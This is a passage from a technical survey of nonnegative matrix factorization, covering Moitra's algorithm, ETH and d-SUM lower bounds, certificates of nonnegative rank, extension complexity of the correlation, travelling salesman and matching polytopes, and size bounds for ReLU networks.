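The proof first converts the factorization into a form that Moitra calls stable. The procedure orders sets of features from smallest to largest, with sets of equal size in dictionary order. For each data point, it finds the earliest set whose cone contains the point. If this set comes before the one the point currently uses, the procedure changes the point's coefficients to use the earlier set. It then does the same for the columns of X, with the columns of W in the role of the features. A change on one side can make an earlier set available on the other, so the procedure alternates between them. It ends because every change moves to an earlier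 set and there are finitely many sets. The stable factorization has the same number of features as the original, and each data point uses a linearly independent set of them.

Moitra's order can give different coefficients from the 2011 rule. The centre of the hexagon equals h₃ + h₄ + h₅ and needs at least three features, so its coefficients in the stable factorization are (0, 0, 1, 1, 1). Under the 2011 rule they are (½, ½, ½, 0, ½). Both are correct, and the proofs need only some fixed rule, even if it doesn't pick the more meaningful explanation.

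In a stable factorization, a few entries of W and H determine all the others. These can be the rs entries in any s linearly independent columns of H, where s is again the rank of H. The rows for the s features in any basis form an invertible s-by-s block of these entries. A data point's values in the same s columns of X equal its coefficients times this block, so its coefficients are those values times the inverse of the block.

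Cramer's rule expresses each entry of an inverse as a ratio of two determinants. For a two-by-two block with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the inverse has rows (d, −b) and (−c, a), all divided by ad − bc. So every map is made of ratios of polynomials in the same rs unknowns, even if there are exponentially many maps. If W has rank t, then rt of its entries determine H in the same way. This gives rs + rt unknowns in total, which is at most 2r². For the regular hexagon, s and t are both four, so there are 40 unknowns, compared with 60 in Cohen and Rothblum's system.

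This formulation also removes the need to list the partitions. For each data point, the system contains the candidate coefficients from every basis, discards those with a negative entry, and, of the rest, keeps the candidate whose set of features comes first. That choice depends only on the signs of certain polynomials, a kind of condition the solvers can handle. The algorithm still has to try different values of s and t, and different choices of columns of H and rows of W, but for fixed r there are only polynomially many combinations.

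In exchange, the polynomials become more complicated. Multiplying out the denominators raises the polynomials' degree from two to at most 2r², and the number of polynomials grows to about 4ʳmn. Both numbers are in the base of the running time, where they increase it comparatively little. Moitra's full bound is (r4ʳ⁺¹mn) to a power proportional to r², times a polynomial in the length of the input. Apart from a factor that depends only on r, this is (mn)^O(r²), the same as in the equal-rank case.

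### How many unknowns are left

The following table gives the number of unknowns for a 100-by-100 matrix, using the upper bounds for the two later methods.

| Method | Unknowns | r = 3 | r = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and Rothblum (1993) | r(m + n) | 600 | 2,000 |
| Arora and colleagues (2011) | 2r²2ʳ | 144 | 204,800 |
| Moitra (2012) | 2r² | 18 | 200 |

On a matrix of this size, the 2011 method has about a hundred times as many unknowns as the direct approach when the number of features, r, is ten, and it has fewer only when r is at most four. In general, it improves on Cohen and Rothblum's method only if r grows no faster than the logarithm of n, while Moitra's method does so whenever r grows more slowly than n.

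The two later counts of unknowns depend on the number of features but not on the size of the matrix. With a million data points of length 100 and ten features, Cohen and Rothblum's system would have about ten million unknowns, and Moitra's would have 200.

In October 2026 Vandaele still cited (mn)^O(r²) as the bound for the exact problem. Arora and colleagues limited how far this bound can be improved by proving that, under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the exponent must grow at least in proportion to r. They also adapted their approach to matrices that are only close to having a factorization with r features, and found an algorithm that is polynomial in m, n and r assuming separability, which means that every feature has a column in which it alone is positive.

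### A yes or no, and factors to any accuracy

These algorithms decide whether X has a nonnegative factorization with a given inner dimension r. To find the nonnegative rank, one can run Moitra's algorithm with r = rank(X), then rank(X) + 1, and so on until the answer is yes. The last "no" shows that the factorization is minimal.

After a "yes", the algorithm can also return W and H, with each entry correct to within any chosen error δ. The time this takes grows polynomially in log(1/δ), which is proportional to the number of correct digits. The exact entries may be irrational and need rounding, in which case the product of the returned factors may only approximate X. This rounding does not affect the "yes", which the algorithm derives from the system of polynomials.

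Baeckelant and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that they knew of no practical implementation of these methods. A rough calculation of the running time shows why. A 100-by-100 matrix of rank three leads to 10,000 equations of degree two in 18 unknowns. Even if the constant in the exponent were one, the bound would be 20,000¹⁸, or about 10⁷⁷ steps. A solver may need far fewer steps on a particular system, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

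Numerical searches can use the same small matrices without trying to settle every case. Ramteke (2026), in *Exact Nonnegative Matrix Factorization via Cone-Ray Witnesses*, treats the equal-rank case. The columns of S must lie in the cone of vectors v for which W₀v has no negative entry. Ramteke's program lists the edges of this cone and of the corresponding cone for H, then picks r edges from each and computes an r-by-r matrix from them. If that matrix has no negative entry, the choice gives an exact factorization. When this fails, the program tries a few additional edges. For 10-by-10 matrices, it found factorizations in 99 of 100 trials with four features, 95 with five and 75 with six. The number of possible pairs of choices rises from about three million to 2 × 10¹⁴ over this range, so the program examines only the most promising ones and can miss a factorization that exists. On larger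 matrices, a well-initialised descent method succeeded more often and took less time.

Moitra's system also cannot determine by itself whether a factorization is unique, because a second factorization could be among those it leaves out. These include any that give two identical data points different coefficients. The system can still determine whether a factorization exists, because every factorization has a stable counterpart.

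Wang and Yuan (2026), in *Structure and Exact Certification of Nonnegative Tensor Decompositions*, decide whether a known rational factorization is minimal and whether it is unique. A factorization with R features expresses X as a sum of R rank-one tables. Any shorter or different factorization must replace some p of these tables with q others that have the same sum. An exchange with q < p proves that the known factorization is not minimal. If it is minimal, an exchange with q = p and different tables proves that it is not unique. In Vavasis's two-triangle matrix, for example, the left triangle's three tables have the same sum as the right triangle's three.

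Wang and Yuan proved that fewer than 2R² unknowns suffice to search for all such exchanges. For fixed R, their algorithm runs in time polynomial in the length L of the supplied factorization, with an exponent of order R². It returns the nonnegative rank and an exact minimal factorization, with any irrational entries given as roots of polynomials. If the supplied factorization is not minimal or not unique, the algorithm also returns a shorter or different one as proof.

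The method's running time depends on R, the number of features supplied, which may be far above the nonnegative rank, so the result does not replace Moitra's algorithm. For a 1,000-by-100 matrix, the trivial factorization X = XI gives R = 100. The method is useful when a heuristic has already found a factorization with few features and it is unclear whether to trust it.

Wang and Yuan ran a version of their algorithm, using the general-purpose solver Z3, on tensors (tables with more than two indices) rather than matrices. They tested 114 tensors of size 6 × 6 × 6, each with a known decomposition into five terms, for which simpler tests had been inconclusive. The program proved all 114 decompositions minimal and 95 of them unique, and it found a different decomposition of the same length for each of the other 19. The largest system had 44 unknowns. The median running time was 0.12 seconds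 and the longest was 283 seconds, although one tensor required a special simplification after two of its systems had each run for an hour without an answer. Wang and Yuan do not present the program as competitive, and five terms is a very small number of features.

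## 2011–2012: limits on faster algorithms and on small certificates

Moitra's algorithm runs in time (mn)^O(r²), so for ten features the exponent is 100 even if the hidden constant is one. Arora and colleagues had already limited how far a better algorithm could lower it. They proved that an algorithm that decides in time (mn)^o(r) whether X has an exact nonnegative factorization with r features would also solve 3-SAT with p variables in 2^o(p) steps. Here o(r) stands for anything that grows more slowly than r, such as √r. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed in 1999, is that no such algorithm for 3-SAT exists. The hypothesis turned out to be false in October 2026, so the bound now needs a different assumption, but the reduction is still valid.

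### From 3-SAT to sums of d numbers

Vavasis's translation of 3-SAT uses more than three features per variable, which is too many for a sharp bound on the exponent. Arora and colleagues needed large matrices with few features, so they started from d-SUM instead. In this problem, we get a list of N numbers between 0 and 1 and have to decide whether some d of them, with repetition allowed, add up to exactly d/2. Trying every choice takes about Nᵈ steps. Mihai Pătraşcu and Ryan Williams had recently proved that if d-SUM could be solved in N^o(d) steps, 3-SAT could be solved in 2^o(p) steps.

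The connection is easiest to see for an equally hard variant of 3-SAT in which every clause must have exactly one true literal. Divide the p variables into d groups. Each group has 2^(p/d) possible settings, and we write one number for each setting. The number has a digit for each clause, which counts how many of the clause's literals the setting makes true. Extra digits ensure that we pick one number from each group. The d chosen numbers then describe a setting of all the variables, which satisfies the formula exactly when every digit of their sum is one. For 60 variables in six groups, the list has 6 × 1,024 = 6,144 numbers. Since N is roughly 2^(p/d), Nᵈ is roughly 2ᵖ, so an algorithm that solves d-SUM in N^o(d) steps would solve 3-SAT in 2^o(p) steps.

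### A hexagon with exactly N triangles

Vavasis encoded a true-or-false variable as four points in a square, with exactly two triangles around them. Arora and colleagues encoded the choice of one of N numbers as a planar instance with exactly N solutions. They start from a hexagon ABCDEF whose angles are all 120 degrees. The sides AB, CD and EF have a tiny length ε, and the other three sides are long and equal. For each number s, they mark the points on AB, CD and EF at distance εs from A, C and E, respectively, and join them to form a triangle. The N triangles are nearly identical, each turned slightly relative to the others. The intersection of the triangles is a polygon with 3N corners, which are the data points.

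All N triangles contain the data points and lie in the hexagon, and no other triangle does. Each side of each triangle supplies one side of the polygon. A triangle for a number not on the list would add three more sides, so it would cut off some of the polygon's corners. A separate argument rules out triangles with a corner on one of the long sides. With 1,000 numbers, this gives a 3,000-by-6 matrix of rank three with exactly 1,000 minimal factorizations, up to trivial ambiguity.

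The full construction uses d copies of this gadget, each with its own three coordinates, and one extra coordinate w for the addition. A simplex in these 3d + 1 dimensions has 3d + 2 corners. Two data points fix two of them, at w = 0 and w = 1 with all other coordinates zero. The other 3d corners must form one triangle in each hexagon, and each triangle selects one number for its copy. Further inequalities force w to equal s at each triangle's corner on AB and to be at most ε at its other two corners.

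A check point then tests the sum. It sits at the centre of every hexagon at once, scaled down by a factor of d, and has w = 1/6. It can be written as a weighted average of the simplex's corners only by giving weight 1/(3d) to each of the 3d triangle corners. That average has w-coordinate (s₁ + … + s_d)/(3d), apart from an error of order ε. This equals 1/6 when the chosen numbers add up to d/2. The numbers on the list have a limited number of digits, so if ε is small enough, no wrong sum can pass the test.

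The resulting matrix has 3dN + 3 rows, 16d + 2 columns and rank 3d + 2. For N = 1,000 and d = 10, the matrix is 30,003 by 162 and the factorization has 32 features. Because mn is at most a fixed power of N and r is about 3d, a factorization algorithm with running time (mn)^o(r) would solve d-SUM in time N^o(d). The bound also covers the equal-rank case, because the number of features here equals the rank.

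For this reason, Moitra called the 2012 algorithm nearly optimal. However, the reduction does not rule out an algorithm with an exponent proportional to r, while the 2012 algorithm's exponent is proportional to r².

### The bound after October 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in late October 2026. Their algorithms solve 3-SAT in time 2 to the power O(p log log p / √log p), according to Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*. The theorem of Arora and colleagues remains true, but it no longer rules out a factorization algorithm running in time (mn)^o(r), because such an algorithm would imply a subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT, and one now exists. The refutation does not make factorization faster, since the reduction turns 3-SAT into factorization, not the reverse. It also does not affect Vavasis's proof of NP-hardness.

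A slightly weaker bound still holds. The new 3-SAT algorithms reduce the exponent so little that, for a million variables and ignoring constants, it is still about 0.97p. Brunner and colleagues therefore recommend an older assumption, Stearns and Hunt's 1990 Satisfiability Hypothesis. They proved it equivalent to the statement that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(p^(1−δ)) for any constant δ > 0.

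Suppose that exact factorization took time (mn)^O(r^0.9). Let p be the size of a formula, now counting both variables and clauses, which Brunner and colleagues show makes no difference to the hypothesis. Splitting the formula into √p groups gives about 2^√p numbers and about 3√p features. Ignoring constants, the factorization algorithm would then take 2^(√p · p^0.45) = 2^(p^0.95) steps, which the hypothesis rules out. The same calculation works for any power of r below one. Under the Satisfiability Hypothesis, the exponent must therefore still grow almost in proportion to r, although growth like r/log r is no longer excluded.

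If that hypothesis also fails, we can instead assume that no algorithm finds k mutually connected vertices (a clique) in a graph in time F(k) times a fixed power of the graph's size, for any computable function F. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, examines which bounds follow from this standard assumption. We can write the clique problem as d-SUM, with k numbers to choose the vertices, k(k − 1)/2 numbers to choose the edges between them, and digits to check that they match. Since d depends only on k, the assumption also implies that the exponent for factorization must grow with r.

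Another refutation that month concerned 3SUM, which looks even closer to d-SUM. The 3SUM hypothesis was that deciding whether three of N whole numbers add up to zero takes essentially N² steps. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, solved the problem in O(N^1.9992) steps. They could not improve the exponent for four or more numbers, but *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (2026) then refuted the corresponding hypothesis for every odd number of summands. Each of these hypotheses gives an exact exponent for a fixed number of summands, so a slightly smaller exponent is enough to refute it. The factorization bound depends on how the exponent grows with d, so only an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than d would undermine it.

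### Data sets whose parts need fewer features

A matrix of ordinary rank r always contains an r-by-r submatrix of rank r. To prove that a matrix has rank at least ten, it is therefore enough to give ten rows and ten columns whose submatrix has a nonzero determinant, however large the matrix is. Moitra showed that nonnegative rank does not, in general, have such small certificates. For any whole numbers b and t, there is a 3bt-by-3bt matrix with nonnegative rank at least 4b in which every set of fewer than t rows has nonnegative rank at most 3b.

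The construction starts with the equilateral triangles whose corners lie on a given circle. They are rotated copies of one another, and their sides all touch the same inner circle, which has half the radius. No other triangle fits between the two circles. A side that stays inside the outer circle and doesn't cut into the inner one spans an angle of at most 120 degrees at the centre. It spans exactly 120 degrees only if it touches the inner circle and has both ends on the outer one. The three angles add up to 360 degrees, so every side must reach this maximum.

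The construction uses t of these triangles, evenly rotated. The data points are the 3t corners of their intersection, and the outer polygon is the convex hull of all the triangles' corners, shrunk slightly towards the centre. A triangle that contains the data also contains the inner circle, so its corners would have to lie on the outer circle, which the shrunken polygon does not reach. Three features are therefore too few, and the nonnegative rank of this 3t-by-3t matrix is four.

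A triangle can fit again when some data points are removed. Eggermont, Horobet and Kubjas (2014), in *Algebraic boundary of matrices of nonnegative rank at most three*, start at a corner of the outer polygon and draw the two lines that just touch the data polygon. These lines meet the outer polygon again at two points, which complete a triangle. If the shrinkage is small enough, this triangle contains all but two neighbouring data points. Every pair of neighbours is the excluded pair for some starting corner, so three features suffice for any subset that omits two neighbouring points. Any subset with fewer than half of the points omits such a pair. This raises Moitra's limit from fewer than t rows to fewer than 3t/2. It also repairs a step in Moitra's proof, which uses shrunken copies of the original triangles. Each data point lies on the sides of two of these copies, so the counting argument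 as printed covers only subsets of fewer than t/2 rows.

The nonnegative rank of a matrix can depend on every one of its rows. Eggermont and colleagues placed eight points in a square so that the resulting 8-by-4 matrix has nonnegative rank four, but deleting any row lowers it to three. They also credit Robert Krone with a family of matrices that have five columns and any number of rows. Each has nonnegative rank at least four, and deleting any row lowers it to three.

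### Why a few conditions are not enough

By contrast, if a system of linear inequalities in k unknowns has no solution, then some k + 1 of them have no common solution. This follows from Helly's theorem about convex sets. With one unknown, for example, there are always two inequalities that conflict, such as x ≤ 3 and x ≥ 5.

Polynomial inequalities lack this property because the sets they define need not be convex. Let x lie between 0 and 100, and require (x − j)² > 1/4 for every whole number j from 0 to 100. Each condition excludes a short interval around j, and together they exclude every x. But if we drop the condition for any one j, x = j becomes a solution. In Moitra's example, the rotation of the triangle corresponds to x, and each data point excludes only a few positions. The system of polynomials for three features has at most 18 unknowns, yet the conditions from nearly half of the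 data points can all hold at once.

### What a sample can miss

Moitra goes from four features to 4b by placing b copies of the matrix along the diagonal of a larger matrix and filling the rest with zeros. By the fooling set argument, no rank-one term can be positive in two of these blocks, so the larger matrix's nonnegative rank is the sum of the blocks' nonnegative ranks.

So a feature count fitted on a sample can be too small for the whole data set by a constant factor. For example, 100 blocks with t = 1,000 give 300,000 data points and a nonnegative rank of 400. In a random sample of 90 percent of the rows, each block lacks both members of about 30 neighbouring pairs, and a block that lacks even one such pair needs only three features. The sample's nonnegative rank is therefore almost certainly 300. A sample's nonnegative rank can never be larger than that of the whole data set, because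 any factorization of the whole data set also gives one of the sample. A lower bound proved on a sample is therefore valid for all the data, though it may be weak.

The example depends on exact equality. With t = 1,000, the outer polygon can shrink by only about one part in a million before the triangles miss more than two points. Three features per block therefore reproduce even the full data set to within a few parts per million, and the other 100 features account only for the remainder.

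## 2012–2017: polytopes that need exponentially many inequalities

Yannakakis's refutation of Swart's linear program for the travelling salesman problem worked because the program treated all cities alike. A small program without this symmetry would still have proved P = NP. Yannakakis did not expect asymmetry to help much, but in 2010 Kaibel, Pashkovich and Theis found a problem where it does. Choosing about log N non-overlapping pairs from N people can be written as a polynomial-size linear program, but not as a symmetric one. Rothvoss then used a counting argument to prove that some d-dimensional polytopes whose corners have only 0 and 1 as coordinates need about 2^(d/2) inequalities, though the argument does not identify any particular one.

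In *Exponential Lower Bounds for Polytopes in Combinatorial Optimization* (2012), Fiorini, Massar, Pokutta, Tiwary and de Wolf proved that no polytope with polynomially many facets projects onto the travelling salesman polytope, whether or not P equals NP. Rothvoss proved a similar result for matching, a problem that can be solved in polynomial time, in *The matching polytope has exponential extension complexity* (2013). The two papers shared the 2023 Gödel Prize.

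### Sets that share exactly one element

Make a table with a row for each subset b of {1, …, n} and a column for each subset a. Let the entry be (1 − |a ∩ b|)², where |a ∩ b| is the number of elements that a and b have in common. The entry is one if the sets are disjoint, zero if they share exactly one element, and positive if they share more. For n = 2, the table is:

| b \ a | ∅ | {1} | {2} | {1, 2} |
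|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| {1} | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| {2} | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| {1, 2} | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

This pattern is known as unique disjointness. It appears in the slack matrix of the correlation polytope, which has one corner for each subset b. The corner is the n-by-n table Y in which Y(i, j) is one if i and j both belong to b, and zero otherwise. Adding up Y(i, i) over all i in a gives |a ∩ b|, and adding up Y(i, j) over all i and j in a gives |a ∩ b|². Therefore

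(1 − |a ∩ b|)² = 1 − 2 Σ Y(i, i) + Σ Y(i, j),

where the first sum runs over i in a and the second over i and j in a. The right-hand side is linear in Y and is never negative at a corner. So each set a gives a linear inequality that holds on the whole polytope, and the slack of corner b in it is (1 − |a ∩ b|)².

Some of these inequalities do not define facets, but each follows from the facet inequalities. The column for such an inequality is therefore a nonnegative combination of the facet columns, so adding it to the slack matrix does not change the nonnegative rank. Hence the extension complexity of the correlation polytope is at least the nonnegative rank of the unique-disjointness table.

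### Counting disjoint pairs

The 2012 proof that this table needs exponentially many rectangles relied on a difficult 1990 theorem of Alexander Razborov. Kaibel and Weltge (2013), in *A Short Proof that the Extension Complexity of the Correlation Polytope Grows Exponentially*, replaced that theorem with a half-page counting argument that also gives a better bound.

There are 3ⁿ pairs (a, b) of disjoint sets, because each element can be in a, in b or in neither. Kaibel and Weltge showed that a rectangle of positive entries contains at most 2ⁿ of these pairs. Covering them all therefore takes at least 3ⁿ/2ⁿ = (3/2)ⁿ rectangles, and the nonnegative rank is at least as large.

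The proof that 2ⁿ is the limit goes by induction on n. Let R be the collection of disjoint pairs in a rectangle of positive entries. If (a, b) and (a′, b′) are in R, the rectangle also contains the entry for (a, b′), so a and b′ cannot share exactly one element. Now delete the element n from every set. Three different pairs can turn into the same pair (a, b):

- (a, b) itself
- (a ∪ {n}, b)
- (a, b ∪ {n})

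R cannot contain both (a ∪ {n}, b) and (a, b ∪ {n}), because a ∪ {n} and b ∪ {n} share exactly one element, n. We can therefore split R into two groups so that the pairs within each group remain distinct after we delete n from them. Pairs with n in a go into group A, and pairs with n in b go into group B. A pair with n in neither set goes into a group that has no pair that would become equal to it. In group A no b contains n, so deleting n does not change any intersections, and the resulting pairs still satisfy the condition on R. The same holds for group B, where no a contains n. By induction each group has at most 2ⁿ⁻¹ pairs, so R has at most 2ⁿ. The induction starts at n = 0, where the only pair is (∅, ∅).

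Some rectangles reach this limit, such as those whose rows are all subsets of a fixed set c and whose columns are all sets disjoint from c.

For n = 2 there are nine disjoint pairs and at most four in a rectangle, so at least three rectangles are necessary. Three are also enough to cover all ten positive entries:

1. rows ∅ and {1} with columns ∅ and {2}
2. rows ∅ and {2} with columns ∅ and {1}
3. rows ∅ and {1, 2} with columns ∅ and {1, 2}

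For n = 2, the correlation polytope is a tetrahedron, so its extension complexity is four. For n = 3, the count gives a lower bound of 27/8, so at least four rectangles are needed, while the true extension complexity is eight. The bound is weak for small n but grows quickly. For n = 100, it exceeds 4 × 10¹⁷, although the slack matrix has an ordinary rank of only 5,051.

### From subsets to round trips

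Fiorini and colleagues used faces to transfer the bound to other problems. A face of a polytope consists of the points where some chosen inequalities hold with equality. Restricting a polytope to a face deletes rows from its slack matrix, which cannot raise the nonnegative rank. So if a face of Q projects onto P, the extension complexity of Q is at least that of P.

The proof encodes the tables Y as the satisfying assignments of a 3-SAT formula with n² variables, then converts the formula into a graph whose Hamiltonian cycles correspond to those assignments. These cycles are the corners of a face of the travelling salesman polytope, and that face projects onto the correlation polytope. The graph has on the order of n² vertices, so the 2^Ω(n) lower bound for the correlation polytope implies that the travelling salesman polytope for N cities has extension complexity at least 2^Ω(√N).

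NP-hardness proofs also use 3-SAT formulas to link problems, but this reduction carries over a proven lower bound on the number of inequalities, so the conclusion needs no assumption about algorithms. The bound rules out proving P = NP with a small linear program for this polytope, but it does not rule out other kinds of fast algorithms.

### Why zeros are not enough for matchings

The perfect matching polytope, described in the 1991–1993 section, has a corner for each way to divide N people into pairs. The slack in an odd group's inequality is the number of pairs that cross the group's boundary, minus one. About N⁴ rectangles cover the positive entries of the slack matrix, one for each choice of two pairs that both cross the boundary of an odd group.

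Those rectangles do not give a factorization, because they overlap too much where the slack is large. An entry with c crossing pairs lies in c(c − 1)/2 of them:

| Crossing pairs | Slack | Rectangles that contain the entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 10 |
| 501 | 500 | 125,250 |

In a factorization, the rank-one tables must sum to the slack itself. When the number of crossing pairs rises from 3 to 501, the slack grows by a factor of 250, but the number of rectangles containing the entry grows by a factor of 41,750. Rothvoss proved that every small collection of rectangles has this kind of mismatch. The proof needs a lower bound that accounts for the sizes of the entries.

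### The hyperplane separation bound

Rothvoss credits this bound to an unpublished suggestion by Samuel Fiorini. The bound uses a weight L(i, j), positive or negative, for each entry of X. A set of rows and a set of columns meet in a block, and the block's weight is the sum of L(i, j) over all its entries, including those where X is zero. Let α be the largest weight of any block, and suppose α is positive.

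Suppose X is a sum of r nonnegative rank-one tables, and let M be the largest entry of X. No entry of a rank-one table exceeds M, since the other tables cannot cancel any excess. We can therefore write each table as M times a table with entries uᵢvⱼ, where all uᵢ and vⱼ lie between zero and one. Its weighted sum is

M × Σ L(i, j) uᵢ vⱼ.

If we hold everything else fixed, this sum is linear in each uᵢ, so it is largest when uᵢ is zero or one. The same is true of each vⱼ. When all of them are zero or one, the sum is M times the weight of a block, so it is at most Mα. Adding up the r tables gives Σ L(i, j)X(i, j) ≤ rMα, and so

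r ≥ Σ L(i, j)X(i, j) / (Mα).

The name comes from the hyperplane that the weights define, which has all the scaled rank-one tables on one side and X far out on the other. A positive entry of X with a positive weight raises the bound in proportion to its size. Baeckelant and colleagues note that blocks containing zeros of X can be ignored, because those zeros contribute nothing whatever their weights, so we can make their weights very negative.

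The 4-by-4 matrix from the first section, with 0.1 added to every entry, shows the difference. It has no zeros, so the rectangle covering bound is one. The four entries of the original fooling set get weight 1, the six former zeros listed in that section's table get weight −1, and the rest get weight 0. A block that contains f of the fooling entries contains at least one entry of weight −1 for each pair of them, so its weight is at most f − f(f − 1)/2. This is never more than one, so α = 1. The weighted sum of the matrix is 4 × 1.1 − 6 × 0.1 = 3.8, and its largest entry is 1.1. The bound is 3.8/1.1, or about 3.45, which proves that the nonnegative rank is four. The same weights prove this for any added constant below 0.2.

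### Rothvoss's weights

For the matching polytope, Rothvoss considers groups of one fixed size and assigns these weights:

- a prohibitively negative weight to entries with one crossing pair, where the slack is zero
- a total weight of 1, spread evenly over the entries with three crossing pairs
- a total weight of −1/500, spread evenly over the entries with 501 crossing pairs
- zero to all other entries

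The weighted sum of the slack matrix is 2 × 1 − 500 × 1/500 = 1. If a block contains no entry with one crossing pair, a fraction p of the three-crossing entries, and a fraction q of the 501-crossing entries, its weight is p − q/500. The main lemma is that p is at most about 0.0016q, plus a term that is exponentially small in N. Since 0.0016 is less than 1/500, the weight of every such block is at most exponentially small. The slacks are all below N, so the nonnegative rank is 2^Ω(N).

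The lemma holds because a block with too many three-crossing entries must also contain a forbidden one. Rothvoss fixes 501 crossing pairs, considers the sets of three among them, and shows that large blocks look almost random in most places. If the block contained three-crossing entries for two triples that share at most one pair, then two of the pairs in one triple, say Ann's and Bob's, would not belong to the other. By the near-randomness, the block would have a row that pairs Ann with Bob and a column whose group contains both of them, so their pair would not cross the boundary. Only one crossing pair would remain, which is the forbidden case.

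So only triples that overlap in at least two pairs can contribute. At most 1,495 of the 20.8 million triples overlap this much with a given one. Most of the proof deals with the exceptional places where the block does not look random.

Yannakakis had shown that a face of the travelling salesman polytope projects onto the matching polytope, where the number of cities is only a constant factor larger than the number of vertices of the graph being matched. Rothvoss's theorem therefore raised the lower bound for the travelling salesman polytope on N cities from 2^Ω(√N) to 2^Ω(N).

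### A large nonnegative rank does not make a problem hard

Jack Edmonds published a polynomial-time algorithm for matching in 1965. It takes a weight for each possible pair and finds the best way to pair everyone up. Given any point outside the matching polytope, another polynomial-time method finds an inequality that the point violates, even though the full list of inequalities is exponentially long. An algorithm can therefore generate inequalities as it needs them, which a single fixed linear program cannot do.

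So exponential extension complexity does not imply that a problem is computationally hard. The nonnegative rank of the matching polytope's slack matrix measures the size of one kind of description of the polytope. Vavasis's theorem instead concerns how hard it is to compute the nonnegative rank of a given matrix. Similarly, a proof that a data matrix needs many features does not show how long it takes to find them.

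### Approximate descriptions

The bounds for unique disjointness withstand much larger changes than Moitra's data sets in the previous section, which lose their extra features after a change of a few parts per million. Braun, Fiorini, Pokutta and Steurer proved in *Approximation Limits of Linear Programs (Beyond Hierarchies)* (2012) that the nonnegative rank is still 2^Ω(n) after adding any fixed constant to every entry, which removes all the zeros. *Average case polyhedral complexity of the maximum stable set problem* (2013) reports that Braverman and Moitra extended this result to constants that grow almost as fast as n. Therefore, no polynomial-size linear program of this kind can approximate the size of the largest clique in an N-vertex graph to within a factor of N^(1−ε), for any fixed ε > 0.

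For matchings, allowing a small error does reduce the number of inequalities needed. The polytope here also includes matchings that leave some people unpaired. Call a polytope a (1 + ε)-approximation if it contains the matching polytope and fits inside a copy enlarged by the factor 1 + ε. Building on work by Braun and Pokutta, Rothvoss showed that every such approximation has extension complexity at least 2^Ω(min(1/ε, N)). Keeping only the inequalities for odd groups of up to about 1/ε people gives an approximation with N^O(1/ε) inequalities. For a fixed error such as one percent, this number is polynomial in N, although the power is very large.

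### Neural networks that solve optimisation problems

Extension complexity also limits how small certain ReLU neural networks can be. A ReLU neuron outputs a weighted sum of its inputs, or zero if the sum is negative. In *Neural Networks and (Virtual) Extended Formulations*, Hertrich and Loho (2024) study how many neurons a network needs to take a real vector c and compute the exact maximum of c·x over a polytope P. The resulting bounds concern the function a network computes, not the nonnegative rank of its activations. They also depend on exact arithmetic with real numbers, because polynomial-size networks can carry out any polynomial-time computation when the inputs are bits.

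Hertrich and Loho use maxout neurons, which output the larger of two weighted sums and can each be simulated by three ReLU neurons. They first consider input-convex networks, in which only the weights on the original inputs may be negative. They replace each neuron with a variable that must be at least as large as both of the neuron's weighted sums, which gives 2s linear inequalities for s neurons. Because the weights between neurons are nonnegative, raising one variable never lowers the bounds on later ones, so the smallest possible value of the last variable is the network's output. The inequalities describe all pairs (c, t) in which t is at least the maximum of c·x over x in P. Linear programming duality turns this description into one of P with no more inequalities, so P has extension complexity at most 2s.

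Rothvoss's theorem implies that an input-convex network needs 2^Ω(N) neurons to compute the maximum weight of a matching among N people. Hertrich and Loho proved that it needs 2^Ω(min(N, 1/ε)) neurons even to approximate this weight within a factor of 1 + ε.

General networks can also subtract, so this argument does not apply to them. Hertrich and Loho showed that any network with s neurons can be written as the difference of two networks without negative weights, each with s neurons. This gives two linear programs with at most 4s inequalities in total. The difference between their optimal values is the maximum over P. The smallest total number of inequalities in any such pair of programs is the virtual extension complexity of P. This is the two-program measure from the section on gaps between the ranks. Black and colleagues found polytopes for which two programs together need exponentially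 fewer inequalities than one.

They found the two small programs by constructing a network. Take an even number N of points with a nonnegative weight on each edge between two points. The task is to choose the heaviest set of edges that leaves some connected component with an odd number of points. The best choice omits only the edges of the cheapest cut that divides the points into two odd groups, so the network has to find the weight of that cut. It does so in three steps:

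1. For every two points, compute the weight of the cheapest cut that separates them.
2. For each point, sort its N − 1 cut values in increasing order, then add and subtract them alternately, starting with a plus.
3. Take the smallest of the N results.

For example, let four points lie on a path whose edges have weights 5, 1 and 5. The minimum-weight cut has weight 1, but it leaves two points on each side, so it is not odd. The end point's cut values are 1, 1 and 5, and 1 − 1 + 5 = 5, which is the minimum weight of an odd cut. The other points give the same result. The whole network needs on the order of N⁸ neurons, while the polytope's extension complexity is 2^Ω(N) by Rothvoss's theorem. So large extension complexity alone does not imply that a general ReLU network must be large.

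Black and colleagues also proved an exponential lower bound for general ReLU networks, using matroids, which are systems of sets that generalise linear independence. The largest independent sets in a matroid are its bases, and a simple greedy method finds a basis of maximum weight. However, for almost every matroid on n elements, a ReLU network that computes this maximum weight exactly has size 2^Ω(n). The number of matroids is doubly exponential in n, and small networks can represent too few different polytopes to cover most of them. Like Rothvoss's earlier counting argument, this proof does not produce a specific example.

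*Tropical Circuits with Scalar Multiplication Gates* (2026) strengthened the bounds for input-convex networks. It showed that finding the heaviest directed spanning tree takes a general network of only polynomial size, but an input-convex one of exponential size. The known results are now:

| Maximum to compute | General network | Input-convex network |
|---|---|---|
| Heaviest matching | unknown | exponential |
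| Heaviest perfect matching between two groups of equal size | unknown | exponential |
| Heaviest edge set with an odd component | polynomial | exponential |
| Heaviest directed spanning tree | polynomial | exponential |
| Heaviest basis, for almost every matroid | exponential | exponential |

The polytope of matchings between two groups of n people has extension complexity at most order n², so Hertrich and Loho's inequality gives only a weak bound. But *Tropical Circuits with Scalar Multiplication Gates* proves that input-convex networks need 2^Ω(n) neurons to compute the maximum weight of a matching. As of October 2026, it was still open whether a general ReLU network of polynomial size can compute this maximum exactly.

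## 2003–2021: the set of all minimal factorizations

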